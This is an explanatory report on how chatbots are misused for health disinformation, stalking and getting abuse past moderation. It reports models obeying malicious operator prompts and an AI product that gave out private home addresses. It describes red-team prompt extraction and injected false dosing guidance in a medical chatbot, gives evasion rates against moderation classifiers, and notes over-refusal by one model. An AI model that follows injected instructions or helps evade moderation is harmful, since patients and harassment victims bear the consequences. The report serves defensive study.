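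The prompts succeeded 89% of the time on Llama 3.1-8B, 86% on GPT-3.5 and 81% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. These figures overstate how often a new jailbreak would work, because the researchers had discarded prompts that failed. But prompts developed against one model often worked on others, so an attacker could practise on a model that nobody monitors before trying a commercial product.

Simple classifiers distinguished the jailbroken models' text from false Reddit posts with 99.0% accuracy. The models wrote orderly arguments, while the Reddit users relied more on personal stories, though both cited fake sources. The classifiers were much less accurate, at 86.5%, at distinguishing false Reddit posts from accurate ones, so a chatbot's style is apparently easier to recognise than a false claim.

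Even the 99.0% figure is probably too optimistic for a real platform. The jailbroken text covered three claims, while the Reddit posts covered many illnesses and treatments, so a classifier could have done well by recognizing the subjects. A person could also disguise the chatbot's argument by rewriting it as a story about his aunt. Pan and colleagues' detector for machine-written passages also struggled with text unlike its training examples.

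Checking the request may be more promising than checking the published post. Hussain and colleagues compared 96 of their jailbreak prompts with 96 real messages to ChatGPT on related subjects. The real users tended to ask for help, while the jailbreaks pressed the model to confirm a claim. That difference could help a chatbot's operator filter requests, but filtering won't stop an attacker who runs a downloaded model or who operates the chatbot.

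### Operators who give hidden instructions

A dishonest operator can put a request for false health information directly in the system prompt, without disguising it as fiction. *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would follow such instructions. The researchers set up five leading models through the interfaces companies use to build products. The system prompt told each model to answer health questions incorrectly in a formal, scientific tone. The researchers then asked each model ten ordinary questions, twice each.

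Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Grok Beta each gave false answers all 20 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 times out of 20. False claims included that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics. Many of the false answers cited fabricated references to reputable journals, according to the University of South Australia (2025), the lead researcher's employer.

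A patient who asked such a chatbot a sensible question would have received a confident answer with citations. She would have had no sign in the conversation that the operator had instructed the model to give false information. Ashley Hopkins, the study's senior researcher, argued that people will inevitably exploit such a weakness for money or to cause harm, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025).

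The team also looked at OpenAI's GPT Store, where people can share customised versions of ChatGPT. They built a private prototype there that gave health disinformation, and they found public tools that already did. Those public tools gave disinformation 97% of the time, according to RT's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail to Stop Health Disinformation*. The finding doesn't show how many people used the tools or whether their builders knew the claims were false. A person who sincerely believes that a diet cures cancer could also build such a chatbot.

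Developers can't solve this by making chatbots ignore operators' instructions, because a legitimate company may need a chatbot that discusses only its own products or plays a difficult patient for medical students. Claude's 12 sound answers suggest that a model can follow ordinary instructions and still refuse some harmful ones, but Claude failed too often to protect patients. Modi and colleagues called for screening the answers themselves. This could work if the model's developer does it, since a dishonest operator would switch off any filter he controlled.

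All five models are now out of date. The later six-platform test didn't measure how their successors respond to a malicious operator, because its testers acted only as users.

### Operators who alter the model

An operator can also change the model itself through fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with malicious instructions as ways to make models discourage vaccination, recommend harmful drug combinations and order unnecessary scans. They gave the models real patient notes and asked for medical advice. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

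| Share of patients for whom the model recommended | Unaltered | Malicious instructions | Malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 88% | 6% | 20% |
| A harmful drug combination | 1% | 61% | 60% |
| A CT scan | 64% | 90% | 92% |
| An MRI scan | 30% | 94% | 97% |

When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sound examples instead, it recommended vaccination for nearly every patient and a harmful drug combination for almost none. This suggests that the false examples caused the damage, not fine-tuning in general. Llama 3.3 was easier to corrupt than the older Llama 2 models, and GPT-4o was no more robust than its predecessor, GPT-4.

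Some of the three goals would be harder to detect than others. A pharmacist might stop a dangerous drug combination before the patient took it. A single extra MRI scan seldom looks suspicious, and a clinic that owns the scanner profits from each scan. An auditor would have to compare many patients to notice that nearly all of them had received the same recommendation.

Standard medical exams would not reliably reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues compared GPT-4o versions trained on false examples with versions trained on sound ones in nine tests, three for each goal. The corrupted version scored lower in six, by between 0.6 and 6.5 percentage points, and higher in the other three. A hospital that bought the model because of its exam results would probably see nothing wrong, as Alber and colleagues had found for models with poisoned training data.

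Fine-tuning on false examples left larger changes in the model's weights than fine-tuning on sound ones. Shrinking these changes reduced the attack's success rate on X-ray recommendations in Llama 3.3 from 100% to 72%, but it worked less well on other tasks. A hospital could check the weights of a model it has downloaded for such changes. A patient using a dishonest clinic's website can't do this without access to the weights, and the clinic has no reason to check them.

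More false examples produced a stronger effect, and the researchers needed a substantial number. This is an obstacle for an outsider trying to slip a few into someone else's training data, but not for an operator, who chooses all of the data.

### The Utah prescription chatbot

A user can sometimes take over part of the operator's role by getting a chatbot to accept new standing instructions. The best-known medical case involves Doctronic, a New York company that runs a telehealth clinic and a health chatbot open to the public. In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system handle routine prescription renewals, in a pilot with Doctronic.

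Mindgard, a London company that sells security testing for AI, began examining Doctronic's public chatbot on 9 January. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes how its staff got the chatbot to reveal about 60 pages of hidden instructions and then to accept false additions, which they presented as official announcements. The chatbot then repeated a false story about the withdrawal of COVID-19 vaccines. It recommended methamphetamine for social withdrawal and supplied what looked like a recipe, although Mindgard couldn't judge whether the chemistry was right. It also adopted a starting dose of the opioid painkiller OxyContin that was three times the usual one.

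#### The note to the doctor

Most of these effects ended with the conversation, but one persisted in the clinical summary that Doctronic's chatbot writes for the doctor before a video appointment. A Mindgard tester posed as a patient with back pain and asked only for the standard dose of OxyContin, but the summary recommended the tripled dose. The recommendation appeared to be the chatbot's own clinical judgement, with no sign that the patient had supplied the false guideline.

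Doctronic's system also stored the summary and added it as medical history to the hidden instructions in the same user's later chats. According to Mindgard, a user could delete the original conversation and start a new one in which the chatbot already treated the false dose as part of the record.

Mindgard didn't show that a doctor would have prescribed OxyContin. It requested no prescriptions and took part in no real consultations, and it acknowledges that US doctors can't prescribe the drug without seeing the patient in person. It was concerned that a busy doctor might trust a professional-looking note about some other drug, especially when appointments can begin 10 to 15 minutes after booking.

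Mindgard reported its findings to Doctronic on 23 January. Doctronic's support system closed the ticket twice, and Mindgard published the findings on 3 March. In Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, Mindgard's chief product officer, Aaron Portnoy, said the chatbot was among the easiest targets he had ever broken. Mindgard has a commercial interest in alarming results, but Doctronic didn't deny that the public chatbot had produced the text.

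#### Doctronic's reply

Doctronic's co-founder, Matt Pavelle, replied that unsafe text does not authorise a prescription. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, he said that Mindgard had tested a different system from the one in the Utah pilot. The pilot system takes the patient's medication from records and checks the dose against outside databases. It can renew only about 190 listed drugs. It can't start a new prescription, change a dose or renew a controlled drug such as OxyContin. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

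Pavelle's argument is strong for the pilot. If ordinary software enforces the drug list and the dose, a user can persuade the chatbot to promise anything and still receive only what a doctor had already prescribed. Pavelle also doubted that there was much of a black market for statins, which lower cholesterol. The user can still lie about side effects or new symptoms, as he could to a human doctor.

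The argument is weaker for the public service. Pavelle described the demonstration as a single session that changed nothing for other users. Mindgard agreed that other users were unaffected, but said the note carried over into the same person's later sessions and would have gone to a doctor. The main protection is then a doctor who notices the mistake. A patient can also mislead a doctor directly, but the chatbot makes the patient's false claim look like a clinical recommendation. Doctronic's website said its treatment plans matched those of doctors 99.2% of the time, which might discourage a doctor from questioning one.

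The state largely sided with the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's pilot page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, accepts that Mindgard found potential vulnerabilities but concludes that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. This doesn't fully answer Mindgard's findings, because a typical user isn't trying to deceive the system. The page also mentions hard stops against dispensing controlled drugs, which do answer those findings.

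#### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Its letter doesn't mention Mindgard or jailbreaks. The board objected that the state had not consulted it and that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because a doctor has to reconsider the dose, side effects and possible interactions each time. Patients who skip that review could stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

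The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and said the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, supported the board. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) objected more broadly that companies were setting their own standards and promising to study performance after launch, and argued that regulators should measure the risks beforehand.

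The state's answer applies only to the first of the pilot's three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | After the system has issued the renewal |
| Three | Later patients | A random sample |

Healthesystems, a US company that manages pharmacy benefits, gives the patient numbers for the first two phases. The state's letter implies that doctors will review each phase-two renewal soon after the system issues it, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in that phase.

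#### Where the pilot stands

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one about seven months after its launch, and no later change of phase is known. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The state has set up a joint working group with the board and begun an independent review. It has also removed some medicines from the list, including one for irregular heartbeat. In July, the list still included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding.

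In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. For 97% of the recommendations, either the first or a second doctor considered renewal appropriate. The system passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors.

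These figures come from ordinary patients, so they don't measure resistance to manipulation. That limitation will matter more if the pilot reaches phase two, when a doctor will no longer review each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The drug list and database checks would still stop a user from obtaining opioids, but they would do less to catch a false answer about bleeding.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a term of 12 months from signing. The licensing board dates the agreement to 6 January 2026, so it should expire in early January 2027 unless the state extends it. Utah has also granted a second company, Legion Health, a waiver for psychiatric drug renewals, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*.

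### How much harm do chatbots add?

False health claims were plentiful long before chatbots, so an attacker may gain little from a successful jailbreak. Someone who wants an article linking vaccines to autism can copy one of thousands already online. In a 2026 survey of doctors by the Physicians Foundation, a US non-profit, 48% named social media as the most significant driver of misinformation among their patients, and 3% named AI chatbots, according to TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026).

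When doctors in the same survey didn't have to choose a single cause, their answers were less reassuring. A third said AI frequently contributes to medical misinformation, and 49% said it sometimes does. The categories also overlap, because a user can have a chatbot write a false post and publish it on social media. A patient who saw the post would tell her doctor that she had read it on Facebook. Doctors' impressions are useful evidence about where patients find false claims, but they can't show who or what wrote those claims.

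A chatbot may also embellish the false claims it repeats. *Generative AI and health misinformation* observes that language models often add scientific-sounding language and causal explanations, which tend to make a false claim more plausible and easier to remember. Finding out whether this changes what readers believe requires experiments on people.

The marginal-risk objection is fairly convincing for determined users. The six claims in the 2026 platform test were familiar myths, and if ChatGPT refused, a user could have gone to Copilot or downloaded a model. One company's refusals therefore barely reduce the supply of disinformation. They probably help more when people seek unsafe advice on impulse, since some of them will stop at the first refusal.

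The objection is weaker against dishonest operators. A fraudulent clinic can already mislead people with a web page, but the page can't respond to a patient's doubts about her own diagnosis. A salesman can respond, but only to a few patients at a time, while a chatbot could respond to thousands at once, in private conversations that fact-checkers never see. The operator still has to attract those patients, and the research on the GPT Store doesn't report how many people used the tools it found. The added harm could be large, but outsiders can't estimate it without usage figures from the companies that host such chatbots.

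## How are chatbots used against a particular person?

A harasser may need only one fact about one woman, such as where she moved after she left him, whereas someone who spreads a vaccine myth needs many readers. A chatbot that refuses 99% of requests for home addresses may still give out hers, and if it doesn't, he can try every other chatbot.

Unlike a stranger, a harasser who is a former partner or colleague may already know his target's age, her relatives and the town where she grew up, so he can recognise the right answer in a list of near misses. Many of his requests to a chatbot look the same as other people's.

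| Request | Common reason | Use to a stalker |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why a relationship ended | To get over a breakup | To get a one-sided verdict to send to her family |
| Find out where an old friend works | To get back in touch | To wait outside her office |
| Draft a message to someone who has stopped replying | To apologise | To pressure her after she has cut off contact |

A chatbot that judges each request separately often can't tell these users apart.

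### Finding a home address

In December 2025, reporters at Futurism gave the free web version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, the names of 33 people who weren't public figures. According to Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Grok immediately returned the current home address for ten of them. It gave a former home address for seven and a correct work address for four. It often added phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' names and addresses unprompted. It flatly refused only once.

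In a dozen cases, Grok gave details of the wrong person, often in a list of people with similar names. A stranger might not know which entry to believe, but a former husband could pick out his ex-wife by her age or her brother's name, so the test may understate the risk from people who know the victim. Wrong answers are also dangerous because they can send a stalker to someone else's home. With only 33 names in the sample, the true rate for current addresses could be anywhere from about 17% to 47%, even if those names were representative.

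ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests, citing privacy. xAI's terms prohibit using Grok to violate a person's privacy. The company didn't reply to Futurism's questions. In a follow-up test, Dupré found that Grok also gave detailed help when asked for advice on stalking.

A chatbot that refuses to reveal where a person lives may still suggest where to look if the user asks a follow-up question. In *Dear Chatbots*, Justin Sherman (2026), a scholar at the US privacy organisation EPIC, describes asking four chatbots for "someone's home address". Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI all refused. When he asked Gemini where else he could look, it named several people-search sites, which compile public records about individuals and sell access to them. ChatGPT described such sites in general terms, and named ten when he asked for a list. Both warned him that stalking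 and harassment are illegal. Sherman never gave the name of a real person, so his test shows how easily a user can get referrals to these sites, but not how often they lead to the correct address.

#### Isn't this information already public?

People-search sites sell home addresses for a few dollars or less, and Sherman notes that abusers have used these sites for decades. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), by a reporter whose old contact details the chatbot disclosed, notes that American cities once delivered a phone book listing nearly everyone's address and number to every home. On this view, a chatbot that refuses to give out an address withholds information that anyone can buy.

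The objection is strong for a patient stalker who is willing to pay, but weaker for someone who acts in anger or doesn't know that such sites exist. Dupré also argues that the sites are cluttered and hard to search, and that Grok was efficient at checking them against social media profiles, workplace websites and school records. Such checks can connect a woman's address to her employer and her children, which a phone book couldn't do.

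Neither test measured this advantage. To do so, researchers could give the same names to people who have an ordinary search engine and a small budget, then compare how many addresses they find, and how quickly, with the chatbots' results. Until then, it is plausible that chatbots make stalking easier, but how much easier is unknown. Sherman mainly blames the companies that sell the addresses. If they stopped, stalkers would lose a major source whether or not they used a chatbot.

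### Writing abuse, or posing as the victim

A San Francisco woman, known in court as Jane Doe, is suing OpenAI over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. According to her lawyers' filing, Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), he used the GPT-4o model to produce dozens of reports about her styled as psychological assessments. One gave him an "integrity score" of 96% and her 26%. He sent one of the assessments to her family, friends, managers and business associates.

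These are allegations, and Doe hasn't seen the chat logs. Her lawyers worked from the reports, his emails and his own descriptions of the conversations. They argue that ChatGPT gave his accusations false clinical authority and let him produce more of them than he could have alone. He could have written insulting letters without it, but her employer might have taken those less seriously than a document with headings, scores and technical terms.

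OpenAI's rules already prohibited harassment and rating people by their social behaviour or personal traits, so the dispute is largely about enforcement. On 28 August 2025, OpenAI deactivated the man's account for activity it classed as "Mass Casualty Weapons". It rejected his appeal the same day, but restored the account the next day and apologised. Doe reported him on 13 November. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, never contacted her again.

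His threats became more explicit over the following weeks. Police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony charges involving bomb threats and an assault with a deadly weapon. He was unfit to stand trial, and in April a court ordered his release because the state had failed to move him to a mental health facility in time. Doe sued the next day. In her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), she asked for an order cutting off his access and making OpenAI check for new accounts. A judge told OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

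The man may have believed what the reports said about her. A safeguard that looks for malice could miss a user who sincerely thinks he has been wronged, and a chatbot that readily agrees with him may strengthen that belief.

Encouragement also features in the case of Brett Dadig, who pleaded guilty in March 2026 to stalking and threatening 11 women. Prosecutors said he had relied on a chatbot's advice while doing so (*Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, 2026). He said ChatGPT had told him that God's plan for his life was to build a platform and stand out (*Self-proclaimed Pittsburgh influencer pleads guilty to stalking 11 women*, CBS News). We can't tell from his account whether he would have behaved differently without the chatbot.

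A harasser can also act as the operator and configure a chatbot to impersonate his victim. James Florence, a Massachusetts man, gave at least three chatbots a woman's name, picture and personal details. The chatbots held sexually explicit conversations with strangers and told those strangers how to contact or find her, according to *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts. Strangers could then harass her without further effort from him. Florence added the chatbots to methods that already worked. The campaign for which he was sentenced targeted more than a dozen women, began as early as 2008, long before such chatbots existed, and used more than 60 accounts on nearly 30 platforms.

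Chat records can also help stop an attacker. A Florida man told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's automated system detected the threat and the company informed the FBI, which led to his arrest, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026). He had also been calling and texting her repeatedly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. He pleaded guilty to charges that included aggravated stalking and avoided prison. A plainly worded plan to shoot someone is much easier to detect than a request to assess that person's honesty.

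### Getting a chatbot to repeat a false accusation

Suppose a man wants a chatbot to accuse his former colleague of stealing from her last company when an employer asks about her. He could publish the accusation and wait for the chatbot to find it. Private individuals are easy targets for this kind of poisoning because there may be few other pages about them, which is also why an invented eye disease was easy to plant. He could also coax the chatbot into making the accusation, then share a screenshot.

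The main lawsuits over false statements don't involve a known attacker of this kind, but they indicate what a victim might have to prove. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as a party to a federal lawsuit. A Georgia judge ruled for the company on 19 May 2025, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025). The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the journalist who received the answer had the real court document and quickly recognised the mistake. ChatGPT had also warned him that it couldn't open the document. By contrast, an employer or landlord who asks about a stranger may have nothing to check the answer against.

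Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025, alleging that answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, included false accusations of sexual assault against him. Google argued that it had not legally published the statements and that no identifiable audience had relied on them, according to Digital Watch's *Defamation risks emerge in Google AI chatbot lawsuit*. Google also accused Starbuck of misusing developer tools to induce the false answers, as TechYes reports. A Delaware judge let the case continue in July 2026, according to Claims Journal (2026), but has not decided whether Google defamed him.

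Google's accusation raises a difficulty for victims of deliberate harassment. A woman who sees only a screenshot of a chatbot's answer doesn't know what her harasser typed to get it, how many other people have received the same answer, or whether the screenshot is genuine. The company has the records that could settle these questions.

A German court has been more willing to hold a company responsible. In May 2026, a Munich court granted an injunction over false statements about two publishers in AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* (2026). The court regarded the summaries as Google's own statements, not just a list of what others had written. Google didn't promptly stop similar claims from appearing after the publishers sent it a legal demand, Malwarebytes (2026) reports. The ruling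 is preliminary, and Google plans to appeal, according to ASIS International.

Grok's images have also led to legal action. Canada's privacy office found that X and xAI broke the law over deepfakes, according to Kanary's *We Doxxed Our Own Teammate Using ChatGPT*, and a woman filed a class action in January 2026 over sexualised images allegedly made from her photos.

### What specialists expect

Court cases and journalists' tests cover only a few incidents. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler et al., 2026) gives a broader view, drawing on five six-hour workshops with a total of 43 specialists from companies, universities and civil society. The workshops were held between March 2024 and January 2025, with one each on child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Participants described their experiences with generative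 AI, predicted changes over the next year or two, and discussed how attackers might use it.

The hate and harassment group expected AI to increase abuse that platforms were already failing to control. More people would be able to carry out attacks, because a lone harasser could now do work that once required a large operation. The group also expected more people to become targets, and one participant had seen harassment shift from celebrities towards high school teachers and students.

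The group was more hopeful about defence in the long run. Models might learn to interpret coded insults and cultural context, including in languages for which platforms have few human moderators. One participant imagined a chatbot that would monitor abuse so that the victim didn't have to read it, and guide her through each platform's reporting process. Another feared that once managers saw software cheaply removing obvious hate speech, they would lay off the people who understand the subtle cases.

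These specialists had handled real abuse, so their accounts are useful evidence about how attacks work and where defences fail. The accounts can't show how often people use chatbots for harassment, or how much of that harassment would have happened without them. The researchers convened one group of eight to ten people for each field and summarised each group's views without counting how many members agreed. They also asked participants to write optimistic stories about AI reducing harm, which may have encouraged hopeful predictions. Four of the five researchers work at Google, and the workshops took place in its offices. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that the format may have influenced what people said, and that expert views may change as the technology does.

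### Safeguards and their limits

The difference between Grok and its competitors suggests that companies can prevent the simplest address searches. A stronger rule would stop a chatbot from compiling profiles of private people, even from public sources. But a survivor who wants to know whether her new address has leaked may make the same request as the man looking for her. Kanary, which sells privacy services, points out that the model cannot check whether the person asking is the person concerned. A list of sites she could contact for removal would also show him where to look.

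Broad refusals also block legitimate requests. In tests of systems that search for information about images, GPT-5 declined to identify people even when the answer was a widely published fact about a public figure, according to *ToolSmith* (2026). As a result, it scored below much smaller Qwen models on some benchmarks. Such a model would refuse a journalist checking a photograph of a politician as well as a stalker trying to identify a stranger.

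Tracking requests across a conversation could help with the problem in Sherman's test. After refusing to give an address, the chatbot could treat a question about where else to find it as part of the same request. It might also detect when a user who has spent weeks complaining about a former partner asks where she works. The user can avoid this tracking by opening a new account or switching to another company's chatbot.

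Wider tracking also means watching people who are only upset. Suppose one in 1,000 users who complain about a former partner is a stalker. A system that wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about ten innocent people for every stalker, so a person needs to review the flags before the company contacts the police. Human review can fail too. Doe says that software flagged her former boyfriend, but an employee restored his account.

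Doe's report gave OpenAI information that might not have been clear from the chats, including that the user was her stalker and was sending the reports to people she knew. Chatbot companies need to accept reports like Doe's from people who aren't their customers and answer them quickly. They also need to verify these complaints, because a stalker could file a false one to get his victim's account closed, as harassers do on social platforms.

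Correction and removal rights work better for false accusations than for addresses. If a company corrects an accusation, the next employer who asks the chatbot may get an accurate answer, but removing an address can't take it back from a stalker who already has it. People also have almost no effective way to erase their details from a model's memory, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude leak personal data* (2026). Getting a people-search site to delete a page can stop a chatbot from retrieving it there, but won't erase what a model has learned or remove copies on other sites.

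Developers can look for these weaknesses before release by testing with abusive-partner scenarios. One tester would play a former partner who knows the victim's age, relatives and previous address, and would try to find her over several conversations. The test should count a usable lead as a failure even if the chatbot never gives the full address. Other testers would play the victim checking what others can find out about her, or a friend trying to get back in touch, to measure how much legitimate help the safeguards block. Kelley and colleagues recommend that people who deal with online abuse help design safety tests, including tests of how well a model advises someone who is being harassed.

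Choosing whom to search for in a test is difficult. An invented woman has no records for the chatbot to find, and searching for a real woman without her consent could expose her. Volunteers avoid both problems, but people who are hiding from someone are probably the least likely to volunteer.

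## How well does automated moderation stand up to people determined to post abuse?

A harasser who has written a threat, or had a chatbot write it, still has to get it past the platform's moderation system. If the classifier blocks his post, he can change the text and try again. He learns a little more from each rejection about what the classifier catches, while the classifier stays the same unless someone retrains it.

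A determined poster's chance of getting abuse through to readers depends partly on the detection rate, which is the share of abusive posts the classifier catches, and partly on the recognition rate, which is the share of readers who understand what the post means. It also depends on how many tries the platform allows and how much feedback it gives, because the poster learns less from a bare refusal than from a score.

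Repeated attempts help a person trying to post abuse, just as they help a user attempting a jailbreak. If the classifier catches each version of a message with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* versions gets through is 1 − *d*^*k*.

| Detection rate | 1 try | 3 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 88% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 18% |

Real attempts aren't independent. A classifier that blocked one version of a post will probably block a near-copy, which lowers these figures, but they rise if the attacker learns from each rejection.

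How many readers must understand an abusive post depends on the poster's purpose. A campaign against an ethnic group fails if most readers don't understand its message, but a man threatening his former partner needs only her to understand. She may be frightened by a reference that means nothing to a classifier or a stranger.

### Perspective and its blind spots

For most of the past decade, the best-known classifier for abusive text was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. A website sent it a comment and received a score for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defined as rudeness likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that its users included the *New York Times*.

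Attacks on Perspective, Google's tool for detecting toxic comments, began almost as soon as it launched in 2017. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine abusive phrases from Perspective's website and slightly altered the insulting words. The toxicity scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. The researchers had no access to the model and used only a public page that scored whatever a visitor typed. An alteration that worked in one phrase tended to work in others, so an attacker could reuse it. Perspective also wrongly gave scores of 65–84% to phrases that denied the insult, such as a statement that some people were not stupid. Google advised against using the software for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors", as *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) recounts.

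*A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) describes how Jigsaw later rebuilt Perspective to process text character by character. This design should reduce errors caused by altered spellings.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests which kinds of abuse a classifier misses, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't reveal. It has 29 functional tests, each a set of short sentences that isolates one kind of expression. The tests draw on earlier research and interviews with 21 staff at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hate, and the other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble it. The table shows some of Perspective's results. Reclaimed slurs are those that members of the targeted group use among themselves, often with pride or affection.

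| Type of sentence | Correct answer | Perspective was right |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | Hateful | 100% |
| Hate with altered spelling (five tests) | Hateful | 68–89% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 66% |
| Reclaimed slur | Harmless | 28% |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | Harmless | 16% |
| Rejecting a hateful statement | Harmless | 4% |

Perspective missed less than a third of hateful sentences with altered spelling, but it wrongly flagged 84% of the sentences that quoted hate to condemn it. A woman who quotes a threat to show what she has received could lose her post for the same reason. The test sentences averaged about nine words and had clear answers, so real posts are probably harder to judge.

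Perspective also performed unevenly across languages and dialects. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97, so someone posting abuse in Hindi might not need to disguise it. Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English, and outsiders couldn't establish why, because Jigsaw hadn't documented who labelled the training data or what instructions the labellers received.

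### What language models improved

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason and offers no direct help with moving to another service. Users of the forum software Discourse are already discussing replacing Perspective with general language models.

Some language models are much better than Perspective at catching plain abuse. In tests reported in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026), Perspective caught 78% of undisguised hate and 62% of insults, while GPT-4o caught 99% and 89%. Three older methods of altering text got about 32% of posts past Perspective but only 8–10% past GPT-4o. The small version of ShieldGemma, a language model that Google built for moderation, let about 62% through, so switching to a language model doesn't guarantee an improvement.

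Automated systems also struggle with ordinary posts. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. None of the classifiers tested, including GPT-5.1, could catch most of the hate without also flagging a great deal of harmless text. The best conventional classifiers often mistook merely offensive tweets, or tweets that quoted hate, for hate itself. The study also found that 80% of hateful tweets were still online five months later, so many people who posted abuse on Twitter evidently had no need to evade moderation.

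Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with these judgments ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They did worst on the slur reclaimed in Black communities. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, though its makers had designed it mainly for conversations with chatbots.

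A platform can give many language models its policy in plain words, which should make such mistakes easier to correct. But when Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, some models improved and others got worse. ShieldGemma improved because it gave both kinds of post lower scores, so it would also miss more real abuse.

### How attackers fared in 2026

Yang and colleagues kept detection below 1% across thirteen deployed moderation systems with up to three tries per post, while over 86% of people recognised the harmful content. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of iterative, human-like evasion. Its automated attacker got an average of 80% of harmful posts past seven leading language models within 12 rounds while keeping their meaning recognisable.

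These results can't be read directly as rates on a real platform. Yang and colleagues' participants knew they were looking for harmful language, so people scrolling through a feed might recognise less of it. After a single attempt at evasion, the most robust system still caught as many as 17% of posts in some categories. Jian and colleagues used posts from Chinese platforms and a language model to judge whether the meaning survived. A check against human judgements suggested that the model's were conservative.

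Of Jian and colleagues' five categories, abuse was the hardest to get past moderation, but it still got through 63% of the time on average, compared with 92% for pornography. The rate for abuse ranged from 47% against GPT-5.5 to 79% against GLM 5.1. Developers have since released newer models, which may do better. The benchmark includes no harmless posts, so a system that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

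Yang and colleagues tried different thresholds on Perspective and a Microsoft service and found that even the best settings gave little protection. Aggressive settings also made the systems much less accurate on ordinary posts.

### Cleaning up the text

Platforms can instead normalise a post, converting unusual characters and spellings to a standard form before the classifier processes it. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, added this step to a Polish safety classifier without retraining it. The classifier regained 6.9 percentage points on their accuracy measure for disguised text, and the disguise changed two thirds fewer verdicts.

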